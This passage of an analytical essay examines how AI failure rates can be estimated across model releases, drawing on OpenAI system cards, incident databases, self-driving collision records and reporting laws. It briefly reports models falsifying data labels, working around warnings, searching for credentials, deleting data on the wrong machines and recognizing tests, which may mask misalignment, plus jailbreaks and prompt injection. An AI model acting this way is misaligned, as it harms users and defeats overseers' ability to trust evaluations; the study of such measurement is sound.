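Simulated rates have the same problem. In April, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would produce about 56 harassing replies per 100,000, and in July it predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI simulated both models with its July method, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the apparent 6.5-fold fall must come from changes in the method. The blogger thezvi complains more generally in *GPT-5.6* that many of the card's measurements are incompatible with those in earlier cards.

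The most reliable evidence on changes between releases therefore comes from measuring both models at the same time with the same method. Such comparisons suggest that the rate of serious misbehavior in coding also rises and falls from release to release. In simulations of OpenAI employees' work, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both took seriously objectionable actions in 0.01 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol took them more often than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra took them less often than Sol. Rates from different system cards are not comparable, but the direction of change within each pair is informative.

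### A new generation

The four ChatGPT releases with production rates are minor updates from one developer, so they don't show how failure rates change when a new generation arrives. The series begins just after one such change, since OpenAI describes GPT-5 Thinking as the successor to o3. Another came in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's system card, published on release day, uses tests and simulations to compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

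| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fell by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor misbehavior in simulated coding work | 19.5% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| Serious misbehavior in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |
| Harm in office tasks, with usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% | 3.4 |
| Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% | about 210 |

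The two simulated measures are the closest to ordinary use and changed the least. Both factors are within the 90 percent range for minor releases, so they provide no evidence that a new generation makes past failure data less useful. But both models continued the same 54,218 old tasks in the simulation, which excludes any change in what people ask the more capable model to do. The average can also hide changes in the opposite direction. Astra misbehaved less often than Sol overall but searched for credentials more often.

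The tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built some of them around known failures of its earlier models, including one that followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which tends to make a new model look better. Astra may also recognize tests more often than Sol. In the simulated coding work, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Serious misbehavior was still 57 percent lower in cases where neither model showed such awareness, so the awareness they expressed doesn't explain that improvement.

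Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, counted 36 false data labels in 100 runs with Sol and 17 in 10,000 runs with Astra. Apollo warned that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognized tests and the evaluation lasted only three days.

If new generations typically changed failure rates in use by a factor of three, the predecessor's record would provide about as much evidence as 0.4 of an observed failure, a tenth of the figure for minor releases. OpenAI could measure the change between generations by grading real conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the same way, as it did for the four earlier releases. That would cover only one transition, and the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have been a poor estimate of the next two.

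## Whether past AI failures can be counted

OpenAI could calculate failure rates for ChatGPT because it could read and count the conversations. To pool a rate over several developers' models, an analyst needs each developer's complete count of failures, the amount of use in which they occurred (the exposure), and the version of the model that failed. Public databases of AI incidents include only some of the failures, rarely give the model version, and contain no exposure data.

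### What the public databases contain

The AI Incident Database is one of the most prominent collections of AI failures. Its founder began work on it in 2018 because the AI industry, unlike aviation and nuclear power, did not systematically record its failures. Contributors submit news reports, and editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered incident. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* calls its contents "public incidents", since an event needs press or research coverage before anyone can enter it.

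The incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Atherton, one of the editors, reports 148 new entries for May to July, up from 109 in the previous three months. He warns against using clusters of entries to measure how often harms occur, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, Atherton had gone back through local news coverage in Kosovo, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Some of the new entries describe events from 2020 and 2021.

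About half of the 148 cases are in groups such as scams, political manipulation and fake sexual images, where people mostly used AI to deceive or harm others. A safeguard may have failed in each case, but often nobody knows whose safeguard it was. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. For example, news reports of a scam on Facebook identify the platform, but usually not the tool that made the fake video.

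The model version is often unknown even when the product is known. Of the first 122 titles in Atherton's list, ten name ChatGPT and only one names a particular OpenAI model, GPT-4o. An analyst could guess the version from the incident's date, but ChatGPT has often offered several models at once.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the model reads the reports behind each incident and labels it by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The labels make the incidents easier to sort, but they can't add exposure data or model versions missing from the reports.

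The tracker's trends are also easy to misread. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, incidents involving generated images, voices and video grew to about half of the total. That growth would lower the share of most other kinds of incident even if they were as common as before.

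The total depends on what qualifies as an incident. An OECD monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026, eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. One of the monitor's entries is a warning from China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats.

### How accurate the labels are

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the tracker's labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then resolved their disagreements to produce a consensus classification against which to judge eight language models.

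The test measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For labels with a natural order, the researchers used a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two reviewers' kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

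Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on the EU risk level less than would be expected by chance (a negative kappa). The researchers then added five clarifications to the instructions, after which Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the reviewers on all five sets of labels. But they developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other on severity, so matching them there is a low standard.

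### From reports to a failure rate

Accurate labels would still leave the problem of turning reports into a rate. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported.

Suppose reports of a chatbot's failures double while its weekly users grow from 500 million to 1.2 billion. Reports per user then fall by about 17 percent (2/2.4 ≈ 0.83). If the share of failures that get reported also halves, perhaps because journalists lose interest in a familiar problem, actual failures per user rise by about 67 percent. The table shows the calculation with invented counts.

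| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | 500 million | 1.2 billion |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reports per 100 million users | 20 | 16.7 |
| Share of failures reported | 10% | 5% |
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures per 100 million users | 200 | 333 |

If the share reported had doubled instead, the failure rate would have fallen by 58 percent. The same reports and user numbers therefore fit failure rates that differ by a factor of four. A new ChatGPT release typically changed a failure rate by a factor of only about 1.6. The number of users is also an imperfect measure of exposure. If each user in the table sent twice as many requests as before, the failure rate per request would have fallen by 17 percent, even though the rate per user rose.

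The share of AI failures that get reported probably changes over time. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny partly explains the rise in reported incidents, and that journalists cover only some of the events that occur. Nobody has measured this share for chatbots, so an analyst can't correct for changes in it.

### A test against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a public database can be checked against better records. California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database. They warn that incident counts depend on the scale of deployment, reporting delays and media attention as well as the true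 rate of harm.

Abraham and colleagues adapted a method from epidemic surveillance. Health agencies often have incomplete case counts, so they classify an outbreak by phase, such as acceleration or decline, instead of estimating its exact size. The researchers defined six phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assigned each month a phase based on the level and recent trend of incidents, first using the database and then California's collision reports.

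The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Kappa is therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

which is close to no agreement beyond chance. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74. On its count, the phases matched in 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

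The two sources could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incident in those months and California had at least one collision every month. Even in the other 39 months, they matched only a third of the time.

The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123), and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The researchers also looked for abrupt changes in the usual monthly number of incidents and found five in California's records and three in the database, of which only two coincided.

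The media account for only part of the low agreement. The database included incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision, which California's records of autonomous testing don't cover. Filtering these out first might have improved the agreement. Someone studying chatbots would have similar trouble matching incidents to the right product, and would have no mandatory records to reveal mistakes.

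Even good exposure data did not settle whether the cars had become safer. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the number of incidents is explained by growing use rather than growing risk. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so these data can't rule out a constant rate.

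Reporting delays make recent products look safer than they are. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in a report. The fitted delay model implies a median of about 17 days, but also that one incident in ten takes more than 15 months. The four ChatGPT releases that Williams and colleagues studied came about ten weeks apart. At that pace, OpenAI would release two more models during a 170-day delay. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* cautions that counts for past years keep changing, partly because of such delays.

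Delays also differ by type of incident, so a single correction for delay would not fit every type. For deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people, the median delay since 2021 was one day.

Abraham and colleagues had no exposure data for deepfakes, so they used the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools, giving older bookmarks less weight. After adjusting for this measure and for Google searches, they found a lasting increase from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result remained under many changes to the model's settings. But bookmarks mostly reflect programmers' interest, and the number of deepfakes people make could grow much faster. The researchers acknowledge that their phases describe reporting relative to tool availability, not risk adjusted for exposure.

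### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues also interpreted the self-driving incidents as experts might, without using California's records. They excluded Teslas, focused on California and looked for changes in who was operating cars there. They identified three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

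Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert reading finds boundaries that the statistics miss. The last two events are close to breaks in California's records, in December 2021 and August 2023. But Abraham and colleagues did the reading themselves and also analyzed those records, so the test wasn't blind. An independent panel might have chosen different events.

The researchers also used the news reports to estimate changes in exposure, not in the failure rate. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so they attributed changes in incidents to changes in miles driven. This is a form of the no-worse-than assumption. News reports can help an analyst work out when people started using a product widely, but they don't show whether the next version is safer.

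### Failures without a type

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a model is good and a 10 percent chance that it is bad. A good model fails 10 times in a million responses, and one in a thousand of its failures is severe. A bad model fails 100 times in a million, and half of its failures are severe. If the first response the developer checks is a failure of unknown severity, the probability that the model is bad rises to 53 percent. That probability is 99.8 percent if the developer knows the failure was severe and 36 percent if it knows the failure was minor.

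Even a method designed to be cautious can become unreliable when failures are recorded without their type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log may not record which of the two happened.

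In one case, an assessor begins with 90 percent confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which gives the assessor 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below a certain limit. A single failure then reduces that confidence. Restoring it to 95 percent takes about 10 billion more correct decisions if the assessor ignores the type of failure, but about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many, if the assessor takes the type into account.

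That case assumes that each type of failure has a tiny minimum probability. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions restores any confidence. Under the worst prior, a good monitor never fails in the way the assessor has just seen, so one such failure rules out this monitor being good.

The thousandfold difference comes from extreme numbers and a worst-case prior, so it isn't an estimate of the error for chatbots. If the monitor has never failed, not knowing the failure types makes no difference. When it has failed and the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the worst result. For two failures, the possible combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

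A good log of a self-driving car's decisions would record the software version, the input to each decision, the driving conditions and whether the decision was correct. Correctness can be hard to establish. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts need a simulation to judge whether braking was necessary. It is also hard to judge whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request, because a log can't show what the user would have done with an answer.

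### What reporting laws would add

Laws that require incident reporting could make failure counts more complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that as of November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. China requires companies to report illegal content. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state. The EU AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents" to national regulators had not yet taken effect when Wei and Heim wrote.

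Booth notes that only the most serious incidents meet the EU and Californian reporting thresholds. The two laws would therefore produce few reports, but those reports would cover the failures for which individual developers have the least data. Companies would still have to detect an incident before they could report it.

California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports don't have to include how many requests the model had handled, so the state couldn't calculate a failure rate from them.

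California's rules for self-driving cars show that a regulator can require companies to report both collisions and miles driven. For chatbots, the equivalent of miles would be a regular count of responses for each model version, and for coding agents it would be a count of jobs. Abraham and colleagues call for better reporting of exposure, meaning how much a system is used. They also want the EU to extend its reporting duty to all types of incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.

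Stronger enforcement could make some reports harder to obtain. Wei and Heim explain that a system meant to help an industry learn can conflict with one meant to hold companies responsible, because people may not volunteer reports that could lead to fines. American aviation addresses this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. A similar system for AI could protect the employee who submits a report, but hiding the company would be harder because the model's name usually identifies it.

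### What developers' own logs contain

Developers already have much of the missing information. OpenAI calculated its production rates from logs that record the release and the number of conversations, and a company can search its logs for failures that never reached the press. But each company keeps its own logs, whereas American nuclear plants report equipment failures to a shared database. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect developers' responses to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents in the database, reports that very few official responses had been submitted.

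Companies would also have to agree on what to count before they could pool their logs. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. MIT's two reviewers often disagreed about severity even though they used the same instructions, so companies with different categories and graders would probably disagree more. If every company graded the same set of conversations, the results would show how comparable their failure rates were.

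Harm that happens after a conversation ends may also not appear in the logs. A request for a realistic video may look harmless to the developer, and someone later scammed with that video knows about the harm but not which model made it. Combining logs with press reports could help estimate how many failures are missing from both. Suppose a developer finds 200 severe failures in its logs and the press reports 30, including six of those 200. The developer found a fifth of the failures that the press reported. If it also found a fifth of all failures, the total is about 1,000, and the press reported 3 percent of them.

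This estimate assumes that press coverage doesn't affect which failures the developer finds, and that conspicuous failures, such as the worst ones, aren't more likely than others to appear on both lists. If they are, the true total is higher than 1,000. The method also needs a developer with logs to search. Programmers have copied some deepfake tools thousands of times, and anyone can run a copy on a private computer, so no company has a record of how often people use these tools or how often the tools cause harm.

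## Whether changes in capability, safeguards and use can be separated

A developer with complete logs can see that a failure rate rose or fell, but the logs alone don't show whether capability, safeguards or use caused the change. If the developer could measure each effect separately, it could adjust the old rate to fit a new model instead of just giving it less weight. For example, if the new model could carry out twice as many harmful requests, and the safeguards and users stayed the same, the developer would double the old rate.

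Harm usually occurs when a person or an agent attempts something risky, the model is able to do it, and the safeguards fail to stop it. The rate of harm can therefore be written as

A × C × S,

where A is the number of risky attempts per 100,000 jobs, C is the share of those attempts that the model is able to carry out, and S is the share of these that get past the safeguards. The formula is exact, because each share counts only the cases that remain after the previous step. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood with a similar product: the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm.

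### A stable rate made of large changes

In an invented example, attempts rise by a factor of 1.5 with the new model, capability rises by a factor of 3, and safeguard failures fall to a fifth of their previous level.

| | Attempts per 100,000 jobs | Model is able | Safeguards fail | Harms per 100,000 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| New model | 300 | 30% | 10% | 9 |
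| New model after a jailbreak | 300 | 30% | 50% | 45 |

If the new model's failure rate is 9 and the old model's was 10, a developer that looks only at totals would conclude that little has changed. If someone then publishes a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and the new model's safeguards start to fail as often as the old model's did, its failure rate rises fivefold, to 45, although the model is the same.

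The earlier drift formula shows how misleading the total can be. If a failure rate typically changed by only 10 percent per release, the old record could be worth about 90 failures. But if the three factors typically changed as much as they did here, and did so independently, the squared changes in their logarithms would add up to about 4, and the old record would be worth about 0.02 failures.

However, the factors may not change independently. A developer might strengthen its safeguards until tests show an acceptable failure rate, so that each gain in capability leads to a matching gain in protection. The overall failure rate would then stay steady because of the developer's policy. The old rate would be a good guide as long as the developer kept the same standard and its tests were accurate enough to enforce it.

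### How fast each factor has moved

Benchmarks show large changes in capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of them in May 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the state of the art in the paper's October 2025 analysis, solved 55 percent.

Such scores are hard to convert into a value for C. No score can exceed 100 percent, so any later improvement on Cybench would appear as a factor of at most 1.8, however large the real improvement was. Scores also depend on the test. In the same analysis, the best score on BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, was 12.5 percent.

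Tests can also miss some of an AI system's abilities. A risk model could include the probability that testers failed to bring out the system's full ability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) expect that this probability would affect the results more than any other number in the model.

Safeguards can change even faster, and in either direction. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate for prompt injection through connected apps fell by a factor of 12. A safeguard can also weaken without a new model. GPT-6 Astra took part in simulated attacks 30 times as often when its instructions ruled out internet access less explicitly.

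Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their cyber study, which amounts to setting S to 1. They reason that determined attackers could get around the safeguards on the models of the time, or modify a model whose weights are public. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

Use seems to change more slowly, at least in chat. Williams and colleagues found that changes in what people asked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 altered each category's failure rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. That was one transition between similar models, and a model with new abilities could change use much more.

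An agent also makes some of the attempts itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it deleted data on the wrong virtual machines. For agents, A therefore depends on the model's tendencies as well as on its users, so a new model can change A on the day of release even if users' requests stay the same.

### Regression on past releases

OpenAI has published comparable production failure rates for four ChatGPT releases, which is too few to separate the factors by regression. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a regression could estimate how the log failure rate depends on a capability index, a safeguard score and a measure of use. With a constant term, this regression has four unknowns, so it would normally fit the four rates perfectly whatever had caused the changes, just as a straight line fits any two points.

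Data from more releases can help separate the effects of capability, safeguards and use only if these factors sometimes change separately. Suppose every release repeats the changes in the example. A regression on capability alone would show harm falling by 10 percent whenever capability triples, because the estimate would include the effect of the safeguards. If the next release tripled capability and changed nothing else, the regression would predict a harm rate 0.9 times the old one, but the true rate would be three times the old one.

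Including the safeguard score wouldn't solve the problem. If capability and safeguards always change on the same day and in the same proportion, many different pairs of effects fit the data equally well. For example, a large benefit from safeguards combined with a large harm from capability gives the same totals as a small benefit combined with a small harm.

Real releases would be less regular than this, but a strong correlation makes the effects almost as hard to separate. If the capability and safeguard scores have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about ten times what it would be without the correlation. A developer that would otherwise have needed ten releases therefore needs about a hundred. At one release every ten weeks, that would take about 19 years.

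Data from outside the company have the same weakness. The SaferAI researchers hope to check their predictions against records of real cyberattacks, but Murray and colleagues point out that AI capability and the attack figures are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of capability. They advise anyone who attempts this to record the abilities of both the best open and the best closed models at each date, because attackers can use either.

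### Changing one factor at a time

Experiments can separate factors that past releases cannot. A developer could take the same set of requests and run them with every combination of old and new models and safeguards, in a closed environment where the harmful actions have no real effect. With the 200 attempts and the percentages from the example, it would expect these numbers of harms per 100,000 jobs:

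| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 10 | 2 |
| New model | 30 | 6 |

The experiment also tests whether the developer can treat the factors as separate. If the new safeguards work equally well on both models, the result for the new model with the new safeguards should be 30 × 2/10 = 6. If it were 12 instead, the safeguards would prevent only 60 percent of the new model's harms, compared with 80 percent of the old model's. This could happen if the new model's harmful actions were harder for a monitor to recognize. The developer then couldn't apply the 80 percent rate to the new model.

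The experiment needs many jobs because harms are rare. With 100,000 jobs per combination, the old model with new safeguards would produce about two harms, too few for a reliable comparison. To distinguish 12 from 6 by two standard errors, the developer would need about 600,000 jobs per combination.

Developers already test some safeguards by running a model with and without them. In simulated office tasks, OpenAI's usual instructions about asking for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended harm by a factor of 2.4. Running the next model with and without the same instructions would show whether they help it as much.

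A staged rollout can measure the effects in real use. The developer gives the new model to a randomly chosen 5 percent of users and leaves the rest on the old one. Because the two groups start with the same kinds of users and are compared over the same weeks, a seasonal change in requests can't explain a difference between their failure rates. If the developer also turned on a new safeguard for half of each group, it could separate the safeguard's effect from the model's.

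Random assignment works less well for studying attackers. An attacker with several accounts can try them all and use whichever has the weaker safeguards, so attacks will concentrate in one group. A short rollout also measures the model and its safeguards better than it measures use, because it can't show how people will use the model after months of learning what it can do.

### Estimating each factor directly

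Risk analysts can also estimate each factor separately. The cyber study applies this method, developed mainly at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, to nine kinds of cyberattack. The study multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. The analysts start from historical data on attacks without AI, and experts then estimate how each value would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

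When a new model appears, the analysts can reuse these estimates by finding the hardest benchmark task the model can solve and looking up the corresponding values. This avoids assuming that the new model resembles its predecessor, but it still assumes that a given score means the same thing for every model, which is doubtful. Two models with equal scores on hacking exercises could differ greatly at writing deceptive emails, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks covers that skill. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, similarly stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

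In a small test of the historical part of the method, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting explanations. The expert objected to all three, which is reassuring about the review process, although the test involved only one reviewer.

The estimates of AI's effect are much less certain. Nine human experts made them for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A language model that played five different experts made them for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower.

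These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. When two estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one must be wrong by a factor of three or more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the estimates more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

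### Factors that depend on each other

The method also treats some factors as independent when they probably aren't. Murray and colleagues give the example of success rates and numbers of attackers. They don't measure the relationship between the two, although more people would presumably attempt attacks that were more likely to succeed.

Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year and 5 percent of the attacks succeed, which gives 50 successful attacks. If AI doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, there will be 100. If the better odds also attract 50 more groups, there will be 150.

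Uncertainty about the factors can be correlated as well. If an analyst's estimates of two factors are lognormal, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, a correlation of 0.5 between them makes the expected product 65 percent higher than if they were independent. The cyber study accounts for part of this correlation by drawing all the factors in each simulation from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about both the number of attackers and their success rate therefore contributes a high estimate of the total.

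Jackson and colleagues explain that Bayesian networks, which map how some events depend on others, can include these relationships, whereas some simpler models in cybersecurity treat the factors as independent or nearly so. But a fuller network needs more numbers, and experts would again have to supply most of them. A developer could get a few from the experiments described above. For example, testing the old and new safeguards on both models shows directly how S depends on the model.

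### Priors for separate components

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide risk by the parts of the AI system instead. Their proposed monitor starts with separate priors for the risks from the training data, the hardware and the model, and updates all three as it observes the system's inputs and actions. They compare the prior for a dataset to a film rating, which a board bases on the film's content without predicting how a particular audience will behave. A developer that trained a new model on mostly the same data could keep the priors for data and hardware and widen only the model's.

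But Banerjee and Raju leave each field of application to decide how to set these priors. A developer could base them on past failures, but would still have to decide how much weight to give those failures. The framework also assumes that the risk from each component changes slowly compared with the system's interactions, an assumption that fails for the model component when a developer replaces the model.

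Separate priors don't guarantee that the monitor can tell the components apart. Banerjee and Raju state that their division doesn't imply that the causes are independent or can be identified from behavior alone. The monitor also has no access to the system's safeguards, so a more capable model with stronger safeguards could appear unchanged. Banerjee and Raju propose training the monitor to identify causes using cases supported by experiments, audits or incident investigations. A new case would be added only after later evidence confirmed its cause, so that the monitor wouldn't learn from its own unconfirmed predictions.

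The framework treats total risk as roughly the sum of the components' risks, which is awkward when the causes multiply. In the example with the new model, the rise in capability adds 30 harms if counted after the rise in attempts but before the new safeguards, and only 4 if counted after the safeguards but before the rise in attempts. The cyber study avoids this by dividing the change in the logarithm of the risk, where the order makes no difference. On that scale, safeguards account for 52 percent of the movement in the example, capability for 35 percent and attempts for 13 percent.

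### When adjusting the old rate is worthwhile

Adjusting a forecast separately for changes in capability, safeguards and use can make it worse, because each measurement adds its own error. For eight kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT, a developer that assumed no change between releases would have had a typical squared error of about 0.23 in the log failure rate. If the measurement errors for the three factors were independent, adjusting for them would improve the forecast only if their squared errors added up to less than 0.23. If the three errors were also equal, the developer would have to measure each factor's change to within about 32 percent.

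Few developers could measure safeguard failures in real use that accurately before release, so for common chat failures the unadjusted rate will often be the better forecast. The adjustment helps more when the developer knows that one factor has changed a lot, for example because it has removed a safeguard or given the model a new tool. It can also help with severe harms when the record has too few failures to estimate a total rate but includes some relevant attempts.

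### Which inputs last

The sequence of steps in an attack probably goes out of date most slowly. Criminals have to get into a company's network before they can encrypt its files, with or without help from an AI model. When a new model appears, an analyst can keep the sequence and revise only the probability of each step, although AI may eventually make new kinds of attack possible.

The number of attackers is also worth carrying over, but for a shorter time. The cyber study's historical estimates mostly use data from the previous two or three years, and Murray and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may not reflect the present. Ransom payments can change greatly from year to year, and criminals change their methods. One well-known group used to encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. Still, a figure that stays accurate for a year would cover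 about five ChatGPT releases at the recent pace.

AI can also change the number of attackers, so the developer has to adjust the historical count. The cyber study's models predict that AI will increase the number of groups that attack small companies with ransomware but have little effect on the number that attack large ones. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities like these than about probabilities. A developer can therefore reuse the historical count with some confidence, but should put a wide range on the adjustment for AI.

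Estimates that link benchmark scores to risk remain useful until models solve nearly all the tasks, after which the scores no longer distinguish between models. Direct tests of one model become outdated sooner. Murray and colleagues write that results from red-teaming and from studies comparing people's performance with and without AI help quickly become obsolete because they apply to only one model.

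The safeguard failure rate becomes outdated soonest, because it depends on the model, the safeguards and the methods that attackers know. A developer should remeasure it for every release and whenever someone finds a new way around the safeguards.
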